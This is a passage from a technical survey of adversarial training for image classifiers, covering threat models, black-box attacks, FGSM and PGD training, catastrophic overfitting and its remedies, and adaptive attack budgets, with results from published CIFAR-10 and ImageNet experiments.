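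MNIST also shows how a network can satisfy a multi-norm objective without becoming robust. Most MNIST pixels are black, and Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ learn filters that ignore any pixel below the perturbation budget of 0.3. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker is allowed to push a black pixel past that threshold, but the gradient there is zero, so a gradient attack can't detect that this would work. Networks trained on all three norms learned similar filters. They resisted the gradient attacks used in training, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the test included gradient-free attacks.

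### Attacks that mix permitted changes

Training on a union of sets assumes that the attacker picks one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested their "max" networks against an attacker who splits the budget, for instance by using half the permitted rotation and shift together with half the permitted $\ell_\infty$ change.

| Data and permitted changes | One kind per image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
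| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ with rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ with rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Attackers gained little by mixing changes limited by two different norms. Neural networks are close to linear near the data, so this fits a proof that for linear classifiers such a mixture is no more harmful than the worse of the two changes alone. But mixing pixel changes with rotation did substantial damage, even though each change was smaller than the training had allowed for.

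Defending against two kinds of change also lowered accuracy on each. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and about 7.8 for $\ell_1$, networks trained against only one norm reached 71.0% and 66.2% respectively on that norm. A single network that matched both could have reached 66.2% in the worst case, but the best one reached 61.1%. It classified every training image correctly, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the network memorised its training data because it couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

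### Patches, perceptual distances and unforeseen changes

Pixel norms are a poor match for physical attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition and black and white stickers that fooled a road sign classifier. A patch budget fits these attacks better because it limits the area of the change but not its strength. A 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 75 of the 3,072 values, about 2.4%, yet it can have an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1 and an $\ell_2$ size of 8.7. To train against patches, the developer searches over the patch's contents, and usually its position, while keeping the true label.

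Conversely, some changes that people hardly notice are large when measured by pixel norms. Moving a picture three pixels to the left alters almost every value in it. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.7% to 5.9%. Training on $\ell_\infty$ changes helped little. The network trained this way had 71.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, but 8.7% once the attacker could also rotate and shift the images.

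Perceptual adversarial training tries to close this gap by measuring the distance between two images' activations inside a neural network, which tends to agree with human judgement better than pixel differences do. The attack then searches for the most harmful image within a set distance of the original. A single distance budget can cover many kinds of change, including some that the developer never listed, but the protection depends on how well the activations reflect what people see.

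Another option is to train on one family of visible changes and hope that the protection extends to others. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* with geometric masks, which are semi-transparent patterns laid over the whole picture. They fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for three epochs with masks on half the images. One network saw a single pattern in one colour scheme, another saw that pattern in two colour schemes, and the third saw random patterns in both schemes. Protection carried over to masks with new structures but not to masks with new colours.

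Six people sorted masked images into ten classes and averaged over 93% accuracy at every level of opacity, although the masks had a denser pattern than the one used in fine-tuning. This figure is rough because it comes from only six people and 25 images per level, but it shows that the right answer was still visible. The network fine-tuned on one pattern in one colour scheme did much better on these images than it had before fine-tuning, whereas the accuracy of other models often fell sharply at the lowest opacity.

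Zimmerli and colleagues also asked whether large models pick up this kind of robustness without any adversarial training. They ran 36 image models through six families of unbounded attack, including masks, inserted objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style, and counted how often an attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The fitted trend against the number of training images $x$ was

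$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} x$$

By this formula, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the attack success rate from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by a similar amount, 13.4 points, but larger models also tended to have more training data, and this formula doesn't separate the two effects. The best model, DINOv2-G, still failed on 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. None of these attacks used gradients, so the figures give little indication of how the models would perform against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

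### Three meanings of "black-box"

Developers can always craft adversarial examples with their own model's gradients. To train against a black-box attacker, who can't access those gradients, they craft some of the examples on other networks, as the attacker would have to.

Papers use "black-box" for quite different outsiders:

| Source | Knows the architecture and training method | Can query the model |
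|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | No | Often |
| Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, non-interactive attacker | Yes | No |
| Kannan and colleagues | Architecture no | No |

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) also defines an interactive attacker, who can send queries, but its experiments don't include one. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) rules out queries. An attacker without queries has to rely on transfer, the tendency of an example that fools one network to fool others too. The attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it using full knowledge of it, and sends the resulting images to the real target.

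A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so the strongest white-box attack does at least as much damage as the strongest black-box one. If a black-box attack does more damage in tests, the white-box tests have missed a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found this with Inception v3, an ImageNet network that had trained on single-step attacks computed with its own gradients. Its error rate was 26.6% under a white-box single-step attack but 40.8% under the worst of a set of transferred attacks. Training had made the network's gradient uninformative, which weakened the examples it was training on.

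### Ensemble adversarial training and the attack that set it back

Ensemble adversarial training breaks that loop by crafting some of the examples on networks that the training can't influence. Tramèr and colleagues kept a few trained networks with frozen weights. For each batch, they randomly picked either the network in training or one of the frozen ones, and replaced half the images with single-step examples crafted on it. The frozen networks' gradients can be computed in advance. Training took 280 passes through the data to converge, compared with 187 for the earlier single-step method.

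Ensemble adversarial training aims to protect a model from transferred attacks, including those crafted on networks that weren't used in training. Tramèr and colleagues support this with a theorem that if a model resists the attacks used in training, its error on a future black-box attack is bounded, provided that the new attack isn't "much stronger" on average than the training attacks.

The experiments testing this idea used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/256 and attacks transferred from three networks not used in training. The figures are error rates, so lower is better.

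| ImageNet network | Clean images | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Own single-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Adding a third frozen source hardly improved the black-box result and made the white-box result much worse, because fewer of the examples came from the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from crafting examples on models other than the one being trained, and that varying those models adds little. A larger network trained this way, Inception ResNet v2, came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition in which attackers had no access to the models.

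None of this protected against strong white-box attacks. Kannan and colleagues reported that the method's white-box accuracy on ImageNet was 1.3% under the most damaging attack in a suite that included multi-step attacks.

Kannan and colleagues also weakened the claim of black-box robustness. In the original tests, the best ensemble-trained Inception v3 had an accuracy of 66.6% (an error of 33.4%) under the worst transferred attack. Kannan and colleagues transferred examples from a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, their new multi-step adversarial training method. An iterative attack towards random target classes cut the accuracy to 47.1%. They explain that examples from adversarially trained networks transfer better, and that the original tests used no source with multi-step adversarial training. This looks like the exception that the theorem allows for, in which a new attack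 is much stronger than the ones used in training.

Ensemble training's ranking against rival methods held up better than its headline figure. In the same black-box tests, PGD training on a mix of clean and altered images scored 36.5% and adversarial logit pairing scored 46.7%, so ensemble training was still level with the best. Maini and colleagues list logit pairing, for its white-box results, among the defences whose original claims failed under stronger attacks.

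A defence that covers only transferred attacks is also vulnerable to attacks that query the model. If a deployed model returns its confidence in each class, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that this would be enough to fool their networks. Models that return only a label are also exposed, because some attacks need only the label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A developer who expects outsiders to have query access therefore has good reason to train and test against white-box attacks, even if the weights stay secret.

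## Crafting examples with one gradient step or many

Once the threat model is fixed, the developer needs a method that finds harmful changes quickly enough to run on every training batch. The most common methods follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They differ in how many steps they take, where they start and which loss they increase.

### FGSM, random starts and PGD

FGSM starts from the unaltered image, computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the whole budget:

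$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x, y;\, \theta)\right)$$

FGSM with a random start first draws a random change $\delta_0$, with every value between −ε and ε, and computes the gradient there. It takes one step of size α and clips any value that has left the budget:

$$\delta = \text{clip}\left(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x+\delta_0, y;\, \theta)\right),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\right)$$

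PGD also usually starts at a random point, but it repeats this update $K$ times with a smaller α and computes a new gradient before each step.

If an attack can change a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels and the gradient points toward brightening, FGSM adds 8. With a random start of −6 and a step of 10, the pixel ends at +4. With a start of +3, it would reach +13, so the attack clips it to +8. PGD with steps of 2, the size Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, needs seven steps to move from −6 to +8, and it reverses direction if the gradient changes sign along the way.

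### When one step overshoots

FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the loss is a straight line across the whole budget. If the loss curves, one step can go badly wrong. Suppose an image has a single adjustable value δ between −1 and 1, and changing it alters the loss by

$$\delta - 2\delta^2$$

The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM increases δ by the full budget, to 1. The loss there is 1 lower than at the start, so the resulting example is easier for the model than the original.

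PGD with steps of 0.1, starting from zero, moves to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3, where the slope, 1 − 4δ, is negative. The next step goes back to 0.2, and the attack alternates between 0.2 and 0.3 from then on. Both points raise the loss by 0.12, close to the maximum of 0.125 at δ = 0.25.

A random start helps a little in this example. One full step from −0.9 lands on 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.08, and about a quarter of starting points give some increase, but the loss still falls by 0.49 on average. Shrinking the budget to 0.2 helps far more, because a single step then lands on 0.2 and does as well as PGD. Real networks behave similarly. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those of PGD.

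PGD could also get stuck at a poor local maximum, since the loss of a deep network has many. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. One run from a random point was therefore about as good as many, so they didn't restart the attack within a batch. The experiment can't rule out rare, much higher maxima that gradient steps seldom reach.

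Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used ten gradient steps of size 2/255 for a perturbation budget of 8/255. They saw no significant gain from more than ten steps, and they warn that training with fewer than seven often produces gradient masking unless the developer takes special care.

### What each step costs

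Each gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one ordinary weight update. Training with $K$-step PGD therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, and FGSM training takes about twice as much.

Measured increases in training time are slightly smaller than this count. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in 780 minutes without attacks and in 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, which is 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, training took 2.5 times as long with two steps and 6.4 times as long with seven. Adversarial training on ImageNet had required too much computing power for most groups, with two earlier projects using 53 and 128 graphics processors.

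### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass for the weight update can deliver the pixel gradient at almost no extra cost. Their "free" method works like this:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the altered batch, and keep both gradients.
2. Use the weight gradient to update the weights, and the pixel gradient to move the perturbation by a full step of ε, clipped to the budget.
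3. Repeat on the same batch $m$ times, so that the perturbation gets several steps.
4. Go on to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

To keep total computation constant, the developer divides the number of passes through the data by $m$. The CIFAR-10 results were measured with twenty-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $m$ = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
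| Free, $m$ = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, $m$ = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, $m$ = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

More replays raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy until about $m$ = 8, after which both fell. On ImageNet, the method took two days on four processors to train a network with about 40% accuracy under PGD.

### "Fast" training

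Step 4 of the free method looks odd, because a perturbation made for one set of images has no obvious connection to the next. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected that any non-zero starting point would work, and that FGSM training had failed because it always started from zero. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and measured robust accuracy using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

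| Training attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's change | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The two settings that scored zero both train only on pixel changes at the limits of the permitted range. A step of 16/255 is as wide as the whole range, so each pixel ends at one of the two limits wherever it starts. FGSM from zero also puts pixels at the limits. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training examples have to span the whole threat model.

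Their main result was a CIFAR-10 network trained to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code on the same hardware. Most of this saving came from a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cuts the number of passes through the data. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD and free training each reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the single step with a random start accounts for less than a threefold speedup. PGD also reached a higher score when it ran for longer, as the last row of the table shows.

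Single-step training did produce real robustness, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues trained networks small enough for an exact solver to check every permitted change up to 0.1, and verified 96.8% of images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Gradient masking could not have produced the FGSM figure. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, fast training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both reached 43% robust accuracy, though free training had better clean accuracy, at 64.4% against 60.9%.

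### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues called the failure that produced the two zeros catastrophic overfitting. Partway through one-step training, accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or, according to *SORA* (2026), climbs rapidly. A developer who watches only the training loss won't notice the failure. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this sudden collapse with robust overfitting, a separate problem that also affects multi-step training, in which robust accuracy on new images declines gradually.

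*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with zero-start FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the network changed as follows.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
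| Cosine between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when both attacks push the image in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The one-step attack had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which would explain why its clean accuracy rose. The cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, but measuring it only once per epoch (a full pass through the training data) does not reveal this early drop.

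A short PGD test also fails to detect the collapse. Accuracy measured with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed. This is gradient masking, so a developer checking a one-step method needs a considerably stronger attack than the one used in training.

### How the collapse comes about

As in the toy example, once the loss curves enough within the budget, some FGSM steps land on points that are easier for the model to classify than their starting points. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls these points abnormal adversarial examples. Training on them bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. In Lin's experiments with a random start and a budget of 16/255, their number surged at the ninth epoch, when robustness collapsed. Regularising training to suppress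 them prevented the collapse, so they seem to be part of the cause.

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, found an extreme case of this when they trained a ResNet-18 with random-start FGSM at 8/255. The network collapsed at epoch 91. From then on, the attack changed the network's prediction to the correct label for most of the images it had misclassified, so the inner maximisation step was lowering the loss on those images instead of raising it.

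Researchers disagree about what sets the process off. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame gradients concentrated on a few pixels. They measure the effective number of pixels in a gradient $g$ by

$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5), this gives 20.25 / 10.25, or about 2 out of a possible 3. Only the $\ell_2$ step reflects this concentration, so the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ steps diverge more as the gradient becomes more concentrated. Consistent with this, their $\ell_\infty$ training collapsed at 8/255, while their $\ell_2$ training at 32/255 did not. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the $\ell_2$ steps were also far shorter. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows a straight-line distance of 1.74, while the $\ell_2$ budget allows only 0.13.

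Pan looks for the cause in the weights. Moving in a straight line from a robust set of weights to a collapsed set changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its value. Pan's explanation is that the weights drift because the training loss hardly changes along that direction, so training doesn't correct them. Pan acknowledges that this explanation is informal, and that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction, which fits a feedback loop like Lin's at least as well.

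Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger, and treats the FGSM pattern as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These accounts could all be true, since they describe weights, gradients and features during the same event. But a quantity that changes during the collapse may be only a symptom, so experiments that prevent the collapse are more informative than those that only observe it.

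### Remedies, and how far they work

The simplest remedy is to check PGD accuracy during training and stop when it drops. It rescued the zero-start network of Wong and colleagues at 38.9% robust accuracy, but it also ended training early and left clean accuracy at 71.1%. Later methods try to keep training stable instead:

- N-FGSM draws the random start from a range wider than the budget and skips the clipping. FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations saved earlier in training.
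- GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a randomly altered copy point in different directions. ELLE penalises curvature more cheaply, by comparing the loss at two random points with the loss at a point between them.
- NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images.
- Some methods adapt the size of the step. Mehouachi and Jabari adapt the norm, moving towards $\ell_2$ when the gradient is concentrated.

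Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty such methods with the same network, data and training schedule. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
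| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5% | 49 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

Zero-start FGSM avoids a score of zero here because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but that depends on which PGD row they are compared with. The standard set-up for the fast methods included weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. The fairer comparison is therefore with the last row, where PGD also uses weight averaging. There, the best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD in less than half the time.

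The averages also don't show when individual runs collapse. ELLE's standard deviation was 25 points, about what one failed run in three would produce. The same runs averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD with a spread of only 3.5 points, so that attack barely revealed any failure. Random-start FGSM varied by more than 5 points.

Success at one budget or on one dataset doesn't reliably carry over to others. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that N-FGSM still collapses at larger budgets, where GradAlign and ELLE do better but require more computation. At 8/255, GradAlign already took 80% as long as PGD. NuAT, one of the best methods on CIFAR-10, fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with weight averaging reached 26.9%. Lin's penalty on abnormal examples, combined with N-FGSM, scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10 but averaged 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points,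 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

In Pan's own remedy, the training program measures PGD accuracy on held-out images at the end of each epoch. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to their running average. On CIFAR-10, the underlying one-step method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training took about an hour, compared with two for PGD.

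A small change in the threshold can make the reset fail. In one run, raising it from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average was damaged too, and the run finished at 7.9%. The reset can't save plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights. Pan also points out that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 the same method scored 27.2%, slightly above PGD with weight averaging, but the reset never triggered, so the score came from the underlying training method.

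### Which loss the attack climbs

An attack also needs a loss to climb, and it need not be the one that trains the weights. Cross-entropy is the usual choice. The margin loss uses raw scores instead, and subtracts the correct class's logit from that of its strongest rival:

$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

For the toy classifier's panda, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the margin loss is 2 − 4 = −2, and it becomes positive when another class has the highest logit. Its gradient with respect to the logits is (−1, 1, 0), however confident the model is. The cross-entropy gradient is (−0.13, 0.12, 0.02) and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident. The margin loss therefore gives a larger gradient on confident predictions, but it depends only on the logits of the true class and the leading rival.

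TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019), which aims to balance clean and robust accuracy, crafts adversarial examples by gradient ascent on the KL-divergence term of its training loss. An image counts as a robust error if the model misclassifies the clean version or if the attack changes a correct prediction. The cross-entropy term addresses the first kind of error and the KL term the second. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a slightly altered copy. Because the attack doesn't use the true label, it may correct a mistake, for example by changing the prediction for a panda image from "gibbon" to "panda".

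Gowal and colleagues separated the attack's loss from the training loss and tried all six combinations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They tested every network with 40-step PGD on the margin loss and then with a stronger mixture of attacks.

| Training loss | Attack's loss | Clean | 40-step PGD | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.9% | 53.9% | 50.8% |
| Cross-entropy | KL | 88.2% | 50.7% | 48.5% |
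| Cross-entropy | Margin | 85.1% | 54.7% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.0% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.7% | 53.9% | 51.9% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.6% | 54.5% | 51.3% |

Crafting examples with the margin loss and training with cross-entropy ranks first in the table under PGD but second to last under the stronger attacks. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 extra images to the training data, the gap widened, with accuracy at 61.5% under PGD and 55.2% under the stronger attacks. They interpreted this as gradient masking. The PGD test maximized the same margin loss used to craft the training examples, so the network was tested on nearly the same attack it had been trained against. TRADES reduced the problem, and using cross-entropy in the attack reduced it further.

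The best loss for the attack also depends on the data. TRADES did best with cross-entropy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but with its own KL divergence when trained with the extra images, at 59.5% against 59.0%. Gaps this small call for some caution, since Gowal and colleagues trained only two networks per setting and kept the better one.

TRADES had a modest advantage of 1.1 points over PGD training on CIFAR-10 alone. Weight averaging added 1.4 points to PGD training. Raising the perturbation budget in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 added 1.0 point and gave higher clean accuracy than TRADES.

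## Crafting examples by other means

PGD training uses the same number of steps and the same perturbation budget for every image throughout training. This attack may be too strong for an image that lies close to another class, while other images could withstand a much larger change. Researchers have therefore tried attacks that adapt to the image or to the state of training, and attacks with a goal other than maximizing the loss.

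### Curriculum training

Curriculum adversarial training adds PGD steps as the model improves, with the aim of keeping the network from overfitting to very strong examples. Bai and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 69.3% for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, under seven-step PGD at 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* reached 64% under AutoAttack in 2026, so the 69.3% is probably high largely because seven-step PGD is a weak test.

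The number of steps is also a crude measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, found that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small. A later curriculum method measures convergence instead, with a quantity called FOSC (first-order stationary condition). For an $\ell_\infty$ budget and a loss gradient $g$ at the current point, it is

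$$\epsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g$$

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear. With a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, FOSC is 0.45 when the perturbation δ is 0. If the gradient stays the same, FOSC falls to zero at δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), where the attack can't raise the loss any further. The developer accepts high values early in training and requires values near zero later. Bai and colleagues list 42.4% accuracy for this method on CIFAR-10, using a small eight-layer network against twenty-step PGD.

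### Friendly adversarial training

A strong attack can push a panda photograph far past the decision boundary, into a region full of clean gibbon photographs. The model then has to learn "panda" and "gibbon" for points that lie side by side. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) names this the cross-over mixture problem and proposes friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the model makes a mistake. In the notation of *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), the number of steps for image $i$ is

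$$t_i = \min\left\{\min\{t : F(x_i^{(t)}) \ne y_i\} + K,\; T\right\}$$

Here $F$ gives the predicted class, $T$ is the maximum number of steps, and $K$ is the number of extra steps after the first mistake. With $T$ = 10 and $K$ = 2, the value in the original experiments, an image first misclassified at step 3 gets five steps, and an image that is never misclassified gets all ten. Early in training, the model misclassifies most images after a few steps, so the attack is weak and takes little compute. The attack gets stronger as the model improves, without a preset schedule.

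Bai and colleagues list 49.9% accuracy for this method on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. That budget was almost certainly used in training rather than in the attack, since the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored only 45.8% against an attack with a budget of 8/255.

### A separate budget for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that if every image has the same perturbation budget, a network can be unable to classify all of them correctly throughout that budget. In their example, a change of 8/255 can make a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird look like a deer, so a network that answered "bird" everywhere within that budget would misclassify some real deer.

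Their method stores a budget for each training image and updates it once per epoch:

1. Attack the image with its stored budget plus a small amount γ. If the model still answers correctly, the new candidate is this larger budget.
2. If the model fails, attack with the stored budget. If the model now answers correctly, the candidate is the stored budget.
3. If the model fails again, the candidate is the stored budget minus γ.
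4. Store a weighted average of the old budget and the candidate, and craft the training example with it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stored budget is 8, γ is 2 and the candidate has a weight of 0.1. If the model withstands an attack with a budget of 10, the stored value rises to 8.2, and if it fails at both 10 and 8, the value falls to 7.8. The procedure needs two or three PGD runs per image instead of one. On CIFAR-10, training usually starts with ten epochs at a uniform budget, because an untrained network fails nearly every attack and the budgets would shrink immediately. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack go into the batch unaltered.

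The ImageNet results below are for ResNet-50. The test was PGD with 1,000 steps towards randomly chosen wrong classes, at four budgets.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Adaptive budgets | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

On ImageNet, adaptive budgets regained 11.7 points of clean accuracy but lost 13.1 points of robust accuracy at 16/255. They perform better up to 8/255 and worse from 12/255, so the better choice depends on the threat model's budget. A smaller fixed budget might have had a similar effect, but the ImageNet comparison doesn't include one. On CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues trained with fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and the adaptive method outperformed all of them. Clean accuracy for ResNet-18 rose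 from 83.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%.

### Margin maximisation

MMA training, proposed by Ding and colleagues, also adapts to each image's distance from the decision boundary. If the model classifies an image correctly, the method searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake and trains on the image with that change applied. Lowering the loss there pushes the boundary away from the image, so the next example needs a larger change. If the model already misclassifies an image, the method trains on the original.

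Ding and colleagues reported 47.2% accuracy for MMA on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD at 8/255. Croce and Hein measured 41.4% with AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which also had higher clean accuracy (87.1% against 84.4%). The two networks come from different set-ups, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone, but these results provide no evidence that MMA improves on PGD training.

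### Smallest-change attacks

MMA needs only a rough estimate of the smallest harmful change, and several attacks search for it more carefully. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack was the earliest of these for deep networks. DeepFool treats the decision boundaries around an image as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats because the real boundaries curve. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss, as L-BFGS does, but usually bases the loss on the margin between logits. It has to try several weights for each image and run a full optimisation for each weight.

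Developers rarely train with these attacks, partly because of the computing time and partly because the examples are too mild. Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image's correct logit a lead of 2, and this lead shrinks by 10 for each unit of $\ell_2$ distance. The smallest harmful change is 0.2, where the two classes tie and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. An attack that used a whole budget of 0.5 would leave the correct logit 3 behind and raise the loss to 3.05. The min-max objective requires the second point. If the lead had been 8, the boundary would have been 0.8 away, and the smallest-change attack would have returned an example outside the budget. Friendly training also uses points just past the boundary, but it gets them by stopping PGD early.

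Croce and Hein's FAB attack looks for the smallest change to an input that alters its classification. Like DeepFool, it approximates the decision boundaries as linear. Its non-targeted version needs the gradient of every class's logit at each step, so the computation grows with the number of classes and becomes prohibitive on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

These attacks are more useful for testing, and AutoAttack includes a targeted version of FAB. This version left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.8% accuracy, the same as an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss. But on another published defence, FAB didn't fool the network on any image and left accuracy at 79.3%, while Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, cut it to 20.4%.

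### Attackers that learn

All the attacks so far follow hand-written rules. A developer can instead train a generator, a second network that takes an image and produces an adversarial perturbation in one pass. The generator learns to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier trains on the perturbed images, much as in a generative adversarial network. This avoids repeated gradient steps for each image, but the generator may produce only a narrow range of perturbations, in which case the classifier learns to resist only those.

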